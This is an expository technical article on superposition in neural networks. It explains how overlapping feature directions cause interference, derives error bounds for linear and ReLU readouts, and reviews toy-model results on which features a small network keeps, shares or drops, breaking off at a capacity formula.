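# Feature interference in superposition and which circuits training can preserve

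## Features, circuits and the three ways training can keep or lose them

A neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions by letting their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, so when a later part of the network reads one property, it also picks up traces of others. Circuits, the sets of weights that compute some properties from others, also share neurons and weights, so one circuit can disturb another. The abilities a network ends up with therefore depend partly on which circuits can coexist.

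Most of the evidence comes from toy models, networks small enough for researchers to inspect every weight. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on artificial data and found that superposition appeared as the properties became rarer. The idea is older, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to studies of embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words.

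### The parts of a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers. For each input, each layer produces a list of m numbers, called its activations, where m is the layer's width. The activations define a point, or an arrow from the origin, in m-dimensional space. To get the next layer's activations, the network multiplies the current layer's activations by numbers called weights. Activations change with every input, but weights change only during training.

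A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In this literature that function is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also have a residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Its width is the same at every layer, so everything one layer passes to a later one has to fit within that width.

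The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over the training data. Gradient descent starts from random weights. It computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. When two circuits share a weight, the weight's update is the sum of a contribution from each circuit, and the two contributions may have opposite signs. A circuit that matters on one input in ten thousand contributes to its weights' updates only when such an input appears.

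### Two features in one dimension

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents or uses, such as "this text is French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered several and wrote with one in mind: a feature is something to which a sufficiently large network would give a neuron of its own. What the theory needs is mostly the format. It assumes that each feature has a feature direction, a vector w in activation space, and that the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value f:

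h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here n is the number of features. A readout is the map a later layer uses to recover a feature's value from h. Some quantities in language models vary along curves instead of straight lines, so the format does not cover everything a network represents.

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents n features as directions in that space, and n is larger than m, some of the directions must overlap. In the loose sense, superposition means having more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single readout still recover every feature's value to within a set tolerance. The second condition excludes sets of directions from which no later layer could recover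 anything.

The survey's smallest example has two features and one dimension. Let f₁ be 1 when a text is French and 0 otherwise, and let f₂ be 1 when a text is about chess and 0 otherwise. Each feature is present independently with probability p. The network stores both in a single activation, h = f₁ − f₂, with French as +1 and chess as −1. A readout with two ReLUs takes the positive part of h as the value for French and the positive part of −h as the value for chess.

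This works perfectly for a French text about cooking, an English text about chess, and a text that is neither French nor about chess. It fails on a French text about chess because the two contributions cancel, so h is 0 and the readout recovers neither feature. This cancellation is interference, the unwanted contribution of one feature to the value of another.

Is the arrangement worth having? Both features come out wrong whenever they occur together, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². The alternative is to give French the whole dimension and always report that chess is absent, which costs p. Sharing wins whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01 the shared code has an error of 0.0002 against 0.01, fifty times less. (The exact break-even point depends on the readouts that one compares. Guessing a dropped feature's average value, for instance, does a little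 better than always guessing zero.)

Sparsity, the rarity with which a feature is active, makes superposition worthwhile despite the interference. Most features are absent from most inputs. Few texts are in French or about chess, for example, and hardly any are both. A network with 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand, has on average only ten active at a time. Let k be the number of features active at once. Wide layers also help. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, each active feature looks like a faint activation of many others, and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can filter out much of this interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest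 on these grounds that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

The harm caused by overlap between two feature directions depends partly on how the features are used together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines an "effective interference" that combines the angle between features with statistics on their joint use. The measure distinguishes a weak interaction that happens constantly from a strong one that almost never happens. It also distinguishes harmful interference from helpful interference, since a feature that usually accompanies another can push the other's readout towards the right value.

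### Why a messy neuron is not proof of superposition

Interest in superposition grew out of the puzzling fact that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the neurons received explanations that captured more than half of the variation in their behaviour.

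Superposition would account for this. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes. But neurons can also respond to more than one feature without superposition. Suppose the French and chess features have two neurons this time, one each, and both feature directions are then turned by 45 degrees. Before any ReLU, one neuron now holds (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the other holds (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to French and chess, so an observer who looked at one neuron at a time would call them polysemantic. Yet the features don't interfere, because their directions are still at right angles. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 returns f₁ exactly, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 returns f₂, even for the French chess article.

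*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) draws the same contrast between rotated directions and overlapping ones. We should expect rotation in the residual stream, because no ReLU acts on its individual coordinates and nothing pushes features to line up with them.

Neurons can also respond to several features when the network has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately. For example, a small network can multiply two inputs x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons then respond to both inputs, although the problem has only two dimensions. Shi and colleagues also review simplified models by Lecomte and colleagues in which the layer is wide enough for every feature to have its own neuron. Random starting weights still put several features on the same neuron, and training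 can leave them there.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, and blames flaws in the old image network's architecture and weak tools for inspecting it. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, even though it may fire on unrelated inputs at different times.

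These findings weaken the old argument that messy neurons are evidence of superposition, but they don't settle how much feature directions overlap, especially in the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, describes a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words and pieces of words) and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The directions for 4,096 tokens cannot all be at right angles in 256 dimensions, however tidy the model's neurons might be.

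### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of weights that computes some features from others. In a simple circuit in the Anthropic transformer, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its strongest connections raise the probability of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Each connection is a virtual weight, which is not stored as a single number in the network but calculated by multiplying the weight matrices between the two features.

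Interference between features also affects the circuits that read them. Suppose one circuit uses the French feature to make French words more likely, and another uses the chess feature to make the names of pieces more likely. If the two features share a dimension as in the earlier example, neither circuit activates on a French article about chess. Both circuits also depend on the same upstream weights, so an update that improves one changes the other.

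The forum post *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes the general case, in which one network of width m contains T small circuits, each c neurons wide. The network is wider than any one circuit but narrower than all of them combined (c < m < T × c). A thousand circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000 would be one example. The circuits therefore have to share neurons, and the network computes each of them only approximately. Over several layers, this adds noise beyond what storage alone produces. The noise has to stay smaller than the signal, which limits how much computation of this kind a network can hold.

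| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of features |
| m | width of the layer or network that holds them |
| p | probability that a given feature is active on an input |
| k | number of features, or circuits, active at once |
| T | number of circuits |
| c | width of each circuit |

### What it means for training to preserve a circuit

When many circuits share the same weights, saying that training "preserves" one of them can mean three different things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

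A circuit may be useful enough that the weights with the lowest possible loss include it. Whether they do depends on the data, the loss and the size of the network, not on how training proceeds, which makes this the easiest claim to treat mathematically. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) proved a result of this type for a linear network that learns a mixture of tasks through one narrow layer. They score each feature by its utility, which is the frequency of its task times the feature's contribution to that task. The best network of width m keeps the m features with the highest utility and drops the rest. A narrow network could at least partly learn any of the tasks in isolation, but the best narrow network for the mixture leaves out the rare ones.

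Training from random weights may not find the circuit, because gradient descent takes small steps downhill from its starting point and can miss a good solution. Theorists have designed weights that compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present, using far fewer neurons than pairs. Shi and colleagues stress that training is not guaranteed to find such weights. Training can also settle on a shared arrangement that isn't the best one available, as it did in the networks that crowded features together despite having spare neurons.

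A circuit may also fail to survive continued training. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a stretch of training, brought it back in a single batch, and repeated the cycle. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task at each exposure and lost it again once updates for the common tasks resumed. Wide networks retained more of it and built on it at the next exposure. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to gradient interference, a conflict between weight updates, which is different from one feature contaminating the readout of another. Their theory predicts this loss for a rare feature whose utility is too low for the network's width, because the feature has no place at the optimum and training removes it. Losing a circuit that does belong at the optimum would be a different kind of failure.

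Circuits can also fade because the training data change. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) examines networks that learn one task after another. Forgetting was worst when the old task's features stayed active during the new task but contributed nothing to solving it. No gradient maintained those features, so they shrank and their directions drifted into overlap with those of other features.

### The cost-benefit hypothesis

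In the simplest account, training retains a circuit when the circuit reduces the loss by more than its interference increases it. A retained circuit is one that the trained network still carries out accurately enough to lower the loss.

The one-dimensional example shows how the hypothesis applies to features. Suppose the loss weights errors on French by an importance I₁ and errors on chess by I₂, and French already has the dimension to itself. Adding chess lowers the chess error from p to p², which reduces the loss by I₂(p − p²). It also raises the French error from 0 to p², which increases the loss by I₁p². The total loss therefore falls if I₂(1 − p) is greater than I₁p. At p = 0.01, adding chess lowers the loss if its importance is more than 1/99 that of French.

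When many features compete for limited dimensions, whether one is worth representing depends on the others, because capacity given to one is unavailable to the rest. Scherlis and colleagues define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. At the minimum of the loss, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal value, meaning that a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever of them received it. A feature whose marginal value is above that level even with a full dimension keeps the dimension to itself, and one whose marginal value is below it even at zero capacity gets none. The derivation assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every permitted allocation can be achieved by some setting of the weights. A circuit that would reduce the loss in a network with spare capacity can therefore increase it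 overall when it takes capacity from other features.

This arithmetic applies to the minimum. Extending it to trained networks assumes that gradient descent gets close to the minimum and stays there, so the rule is a hypothesis to be tested. It would count against the rule if training never found a circuit that would have a net benefit, or lost one that still had a net benefit. Connections that persist although they do no good could also count against it. The Anthropic transformer has some of these, known as interference weights. One of them raises the probability that "utions" will follow the token "IN", a sequence that never occurs in the training data.

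## How overlapping directions produce errors

The cost-benefit hypothesis compares a circuit's benefit with its interference, so testing the hypothesis requires calculating that interference. The amount depends on both the feature directions and the readout that a later layer uses.

### What a linear readout picks up

The simplest readout for feature i takes the dot product of the activations with a readout direction vᵢ: it multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Let ξ be whatever part of the activations the features don't account for, so that h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ + ξ. The reading then splits into three terms, which Shi and colleagues call signal, cross-talk and residual:

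vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

The signal is the feature's true value times the readout's gain, vᵢ·wᵢ, so it equals the true value when the gain is 1. The cross-talk, or interference, is the sum of every other feature's value times the overlap between that feature's direction and the readout direction. Absent features add nothing to this sum, so sparsity reduces cross-talk without changing any direction.

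The formula has no term for the overlap between feature directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction at an acute angle in a plane. Both readings are exact if each feature's readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The paper also constructs large sets in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and every reading is still accurate, but those sets need long vectors. When all the vectors have length close to 1, each readout direction has to line up with its own feature direction, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

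### The least possible overlap

Two features in a plane leave room for exact readouts, but more features than dimensions do not. Suppose that every feature direction has length 1 and that the readout is tied to the encoder, meaning that each feature's own direction serves as its readout direction (vᵢ = wᵢ). Then the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, come to at least

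n(n − m)/m

The proof uses the n-by-n matrix of dot products wᵢ·wⱼ. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero because the vectors have only m dimensions. The squares of m numbers that add up to n total at least n²/m, with the minimum reached when each number is n/m. Because the matrix is symmetric, its squared entries add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n, or n(n − m)/m, for the squared dot products between different vectors.

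Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions meet this bound exactly. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap of 0.309 each, and two other directions at 144 degrees, with an overlap of −0.809 each. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, so the total for all five features is 7.5, which equals the formula's 5 × 3/2.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the bound still applies to an untied readout if it keeps a gain of 1 for every feature. Without this condition, a readout could cut its cross-talk by a factor of ten just by dividing all its outputs by ten, which would make the features no easier to tell apart.

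Lowering the gain can still reduce the squared error, though. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is no residual. The tied readout then has an expected squared error of at least n(n − m)/m, while Shi and colleagues show that the best free linear readout can reach n − m. For the pentagon, the errors are 7.5 and 3. The better readout is the tied one multiplied by 0.4. This scales each feature to 40% of its true value, which adds 0.36 to the squared error per feature but reduces the cross-talk from 1.5 to 0.24.

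Giving two of the five features a dimension each and ignoring the other three would also leave an error of 3. So a linear readout gains nothing from superposition when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because it scales the error of both arrangements equally. This agrees with the linear networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which never represented more features than they had dimensions. Sharing dimensions starts to help when a nonlinear readout removes some of the cross-talk, or when the features are correlated.

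The bound is also a poor test of whether a network has arranged its features well. Borobia and colleagues computed the ratio of the cross-talk under the best readout with a gain of 1 to the minimum possible. The ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for random directions, but between 1.0055 and 1.2018 for 40 sets of directions from language models. Most of these sets came from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break activations down into many rarely active features. Sparse autoencoders fitted to a randomly initialised copy of one model gave ratios of only 1.0038 to 1.0065, so in that model the excess came from what it had learned and not from the fitting.

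Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee readable features either. A network that used the same m perpendicular directions for each of two sets of features would reach it exactly, but no readout could distinguish two features that share a direction.

### How a ReLU filters cross-talk

When three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, each pair has an overlap of −½. The total squared overlap is 1.5, the minimum for three features in two dimensions. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, the tied readout gives linear readings of t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU after the readout sets the two negative readings to zero, so all three features are recovered exactly for any positive t.

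The errors get worse as more features become active. If two features both have value t, each reduces the other's reading to t/2. If one has value 1 and the other 0.4, the first reads as 0.8 and the second disappears because its reading, 0.4 − 0.5, is negative. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it would be if none were active, so no readout, however complicated, can distinguish the two cases.

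The ReLU therefore removes negative cross-talk on absent features, but it can't correct the readings of features that are active together. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. *Toy Models of Superposition* splits the loss by the number of active features and finds that, when features are very sparse, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss. For example, with five independent features that are each active 5% of the time, 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one. On those inputs, negative cross-talk adds no loss, which explains why training favored it.

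However, at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps altogether. Four directions in a plane can do so if they form two opposite pairs at right angles, but the five directions of the pentagon can't. When one feature of the pentagon has value 1, the ReLU removes the readings of −0.809 on the two distant features but leaves 0.309 on each neighbour.

A negative bias can remove these too. Subtracting 0.309 from every reading before the ReLU brings the neighbours to zero, but it also reduces the active feature from 1 to 0.691. The network can compensate by lengthening its feature directions, although this also increases the cross-talk. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a feature with value 1 comes out as 1 and its neighbours as 0.

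That solution works perfectly for a feature that is either fully on or off. It works much less well for a feature that varies in strength. A true value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.309 comes out as 0. The features in *Toy Models of Superposition* varied between 0 and 1, and the trained pentagons used only a slight negative bias with somewhat longer directions. A network that only has to detect whether a feature is present can therefore filter out more interference than one that has to recover the feature's exact strength.

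### Twenty false readings

Larger networks have many small overlaps instead of a few large ones. For example, a layer of width m = 1000 with a tied readout might store 100,000 features along random directions of length 1. On a given input, k = 20 features are active, each with value 1.

The overlap between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m, or about 0.03. An absent feature's reading is the sum of 20 such overlaps. Since some are positive and others negative, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √(k/m) = √0.02, about 0.14. An active feature's reading has a similar spread around 1.

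A natural rule is to count a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. For an absent feature, this threshold is about 3.5 standard deviations above the average reading. If the cross-talk follows a bell curve, roughly 2 in 10,000 absent features will exceed it. With 100,000 features, that gives about 20 false positives, as many as there are active features, so about half of the features counted as present are absent.

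Missed features are much less common. An active feature is about as likely to fall below the threshold as an absent one is to rise above it, but only 20 features are active, so the readout misses one on about 1 input in 350. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the false readings to about one per input, but the readout then misses a feature on about 1 input in 27.

The expected number of false readings rises steeply with k, so a modest increase in the number of active features can make an almost perfect readout useless. The expected number is 0.03 with 10 active features, 20 with 20, and about 620 with 40. Doubling the width m has the same effect as halving k, because the standard deviation depends only on k/m.

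The bell curve is an approximation, but Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, tested it in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once. Over 40,000 trials per setting, the predicted failure rate approached the measured one as failures became rare. Vompa also proves a bound that doesn't rely on the approximation. For a fixed set of k active features and random directions, with no residual, all n readings are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least

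(2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For the example above, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 2,700 dimensions. This is cautious, since the bell-curve estimate gives only about one false reading in 35 inputs at 2,000 dimensions.

### The price of reading every combination

Vompa's guarantee covers one set of active features at a time, so there can still be sets of 20 features whose overlaps with another feature all have the same sign, making the cross-talk add up instead of cancelling. Garg and colleagues ask how wide the layer must be if a single linear map has to read all n features to within ε for every combination of k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1.

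One way to guarantee this is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that the cross-talk stays below ε even if all the active features push a reading in the same direction. Random directions have overlaps this small once the width is of order k² log n/ε². For the example with 100,000 features, Vompa's guarantee requires 2,700 dimensions, while the explicit version of this formula gives about 74,000, which leaves hardly any superposition.

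Perhaps a cleverer arrangement could do better? Garg and colleagues proved that it could not do much better. For a fixed ε, and n large enough relative to k, any linear map that meets the requirement needs a width of at least order

(k²/log k) × log(n/k)

The proof again uses the fact that the matrix of readings has at most m independent rows. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if the width is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature's readout picks up more than ε/k from the other. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then shows that there are enough of these pairs that some readout picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together.

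Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't lower this requirement for detecting whether each feature is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a threshold separates present from absent after the ReLU, some threshold also separates them before it. This is consistent with the triangle, where the ReLU removed cross-talk from inputs with one active feature but couldn't remove it from the input with all three.

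Other decoders need far less width than a linear map. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, provides one that decodes all the features together. It selects the combination of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, it can recover every combination of k features exactly from a width of order k log(n/k). Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the width this decoder needs, whereas it nearly quadruples the width a linear map needs.

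| Readout | What it guarantees | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every combination of k features, to within ε | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| One linear map, random directions | a given combination, with high probability, to within ε | k log n is enough |
| Sparse recovery | every combination of k features, exactly | k log(n/k) is enough |

A neuron can't carry out sparse recovery because it computes only one weighted sum and one nonlinear function. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can implement related iterative decoders over several layers, but the proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The linear results are the relevant ones for a circuit that reads its inputs in a single step.

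Of the two linear guarantees, the typical-case one seems a better guide to which features are worth keeping in training. A combination of features that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the network reads it completely wrong, so we should expect training to leave some bad combinations uncorrected. The worst case matters more for inputs designed to exploit the overlaps. Vompa's result assumes random directions, which trained networks do not have.

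### When overlap helps

Real features often occur together, although the calculations so far have mostly treated them as unrelated. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions. When there wasn't enough room, the networks placed these features side by side, and with even less room, they merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where the ReLU could remove the cross-talk.

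When two features occur together, cross-talk between them can make both readings more accurate. Suppose they always occur together with the same value f, and the network stores both in one dimension, with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. The activation is then √2 f, and the tied readout returns f for both features without any ReLU. Each feature contributes only f/2 to its own reading, and cross-talk from the other supplies the missing f/2.

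*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for a linear network. If the values of all n features vary along at most m independent directions (their covariance matrix has rank at most m), the best arrangement makes the cross-talk on feature i equal to (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, and every reading is exact. The bound on total overlap still holds in some form, but the overlaps no longer cause errors because the data never contain the combinations of feature values that would produce them.

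This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its feature directions add up to m, compared with about n for a network that keeps n separate features and filters the cross-talk. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, therefore favors this arrangement, as does having very few dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle like the months, with neighbours often active together. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU placed the features around a circle, so that neighbours reinforced each other. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own.

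The next experiment used real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to compress and reconstruct this record. The months again formed a circle. No two were perpendicular, yet a linear readout recovered 98% of the variation in them. "December" also contributed to the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled.

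Cross-talk can help a network reconstruct a feature that would otherwise be almost unreadable, as it did with the word "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the variation in the word, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages containing it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias kept the network from outputting it.

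The two ways of handling overlap can therefore coexist in one network. In a version with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover at least 50% of the variation in 522 words, the most frequent ones. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear readout. The researchers can't yet fully explain when each mechanism dominates, and their main network is a simple one with a tied readout. However, a small two-layer transformer also grouped related words and arranged the months in a circle. Such clusters may partly explain why Borobia and colleagues found more cross-talk in trained models than among random directions.

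Support from context makes it harder to tell whether a network has retained a feature. Words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variation still had directions close to those of words with related meanings. Those directions reflected which other words each word usually appears with, and the network stored little about whether the word itself was present. A sensible-looking direction is therefore weak evidence that a circuit can use the feature.

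Overlap also makes a word's reading depend on the words that usually appear with it. "Christmas" alone in the input produced a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1, and the network relied on words such as "December" to supply much of the rest. The negative bias that prevents false readings of "Christmas" in ordinary December passages also weakens the true reading when the word appears in an unusual context. A circuit that uses this feature would get a much weaker signal from a passage about Christmas in July.

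## Which features a small network keeps, shares or drops

The calculations so far took the feature directions as given. Training sets those directions, and it can leave a feature without one. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies this in a network trained only to compress a list of feature values into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list.

### The storage model

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has two steps:

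h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. Column i is the feature direction wᵢ. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each feature direction, so the readout is tied, and b adds one bias per feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = average over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ represents how much a real network's task would depend on the feature. In a network that classifies dog breeds, for example, an error about floppy ears reduces accuracy more than an error about most other details.

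After training, the length of wᵢ is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Overlaps between wᵢ and the other directions show whether the feature shares its dimension. A feature can therefore get its own dimension, share one, or go unrepresented.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the networks gave the five most important features a dimension each and output the average value of each of the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, the networks stored extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. This began among the less important features and spread to the most important ones only when features were very rare. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

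The same progression appears with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each was active with probability p = 0.2, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at p = 0.1 it arranged all five as a pentagon.

The loss on inputs with a single active feature helps to explain why pairs come first. If that feature has value 1, the loss, summed over the possible features, is

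Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum is the loss from reconstructing the active feature badly, and it shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the loss from interference on absent features. Two features represented in opposite directions add nothing to the right-hand sum, so such a pair interferes only on inputs that contain both features.

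### A threshold worked by hand

The French and chess features can illustrate when interference becomes too great for features to share a dimension. Suppose they now measure how much of a text is in French and how much is about chess, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each feature is active independently with probability p. French has importance 1, chess has importance I, and the network has one dimension.

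If the two directions are opposite and have length 1, then h = f₁ − f₂, and the readout is exact unless both features are active. Take a text with a French value of 0.7 and a chess value of 0.4. Here h is 0.3, so the readout gives 0.3 for French and 0 for chess. Both errors equal 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, so the expected loss is

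p²(1 + I)/6

The alternative is to give French the whole dimension and always output the average value of chess, p/2. French then costs nothing, and chess costs its variance times its importance:

I(p/3 − p²/4)

For p below 4/5, sharing has the lower loss when

I > 2p/(4 − 5p)

At p = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.057, so chess is worth storing even if errors on it matter far less than errors on French. For rare features, this threshold is about half the one for on/off features, because when two graded features occur together, each loses only the smaller of the two values. If the features are equally important, sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7.

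A third option is to give chess the dimension and drop French. This beats sharing when I is above (4 − 5p)/2p, which is 17.5 at p = 0.1. As chess becomes more important, it goes from being unrepresented, to sharing the dimension with French, to having the dimension to itself. The range of importances that favors sharing narrows as the features become more common, and disappears at p = 4/7.

These thresholds come from comparing fixed candidates, and other weights could do better than any of them. For instance, lengthening the directions slightly recovers part of the stronger feature on texts that contain both features and adds little loss on other texts. At p = 0.1, the best lengthening reduces the loss of the shared arrangement by only about 0.3%.

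The choice of candidates matters more when features are common. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the model without biases, which revealed an additional regime. In this regime, both weights are near 1/√2 and the network outputs the average of the two values for both features. With equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. Dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3, since there is no bias to supply its average. Merging two unrelated features can therefore be better than dropping one, and when p is above 4/7 it also has a lower loss than placing them in opposite directions.

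### The phase diagram

*Toy Models of Superposition* maps these outcomes for two features in one dimension. One axis is the extra feature's importance, from 0.1 to 10 times the other feature's, and the other axis is the probability p, from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. They also made a theoretical map by calculating which of the three candidates above had the lowest loss.

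Both maps have three regions with sharp boundaries, which is why the paper compares them to phase diagrams in physics. On a boundary in the theoretical map, two arrangements have exactly the same loss. A slight change in importance or sparsity then changes which arrangement is best, and the best weights jump. The theoretical map shows the best of three candidate arrangements, while the other map shows what trained networks reached. Their agreement suggests that training usually found the best candidate in this small problem, but neither map was made by calculating the full optimum.

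Adding a third feature and a second dimension changes the thresholds. Suppose all three features have p = 0.1, two have importance 1, and the extra one has importance I. If the extra feature shares a dimension with one of the others, the loss is p²(1 + I)/6. If the other two share a dimension and the extra feature has its own, the loss is p²/3, which is lower whenever I is above 1. With two features and only one dimension, the extra feature needed an importance of 17.5 to have the dimension to itself, because the network would then have to drop the other feature. Whether a feature shares a dimension therefore depends partly on how the network can represent the remaining features if it doesn't.

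The theoretical map for three features compares these two arrangements with dropping the extra feature or one of the others. It omits the triangle, in which all three features share the plane. This makes little difference for rare features of equal importance, because the triangle's loss is about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for a pair and a separate feature.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

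Networks trained on many features arranged them in a small set of shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at a range of sparsities. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself and found that the fractions clustered around a few values.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
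| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (two squares, one twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsities. A 30-dimensional layer has room for many of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces, and features in different shapes don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an opposite pair perpendicular to it. The features in the triangle then have 2/3 of a dimension each and those in the pair have 1/2 each, instead of all five having 3/5.

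Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves. The solutions overlap because spreading directions apart to reduce interference is a mathematically similar problem. But Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat geometry is at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

Real features differ in frequency and importance, which distorts the shapes they form. In one experiment, five equally important features formed a regular pentagon at p = 0.05. When the researchers made one feature more common, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs that left out the rare feature, so a network can suddenly lose a feature whose frequency declines gradually.

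### Capacity as a budget

The fractions in the table are capacities as Scherlis and colleagues define them. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

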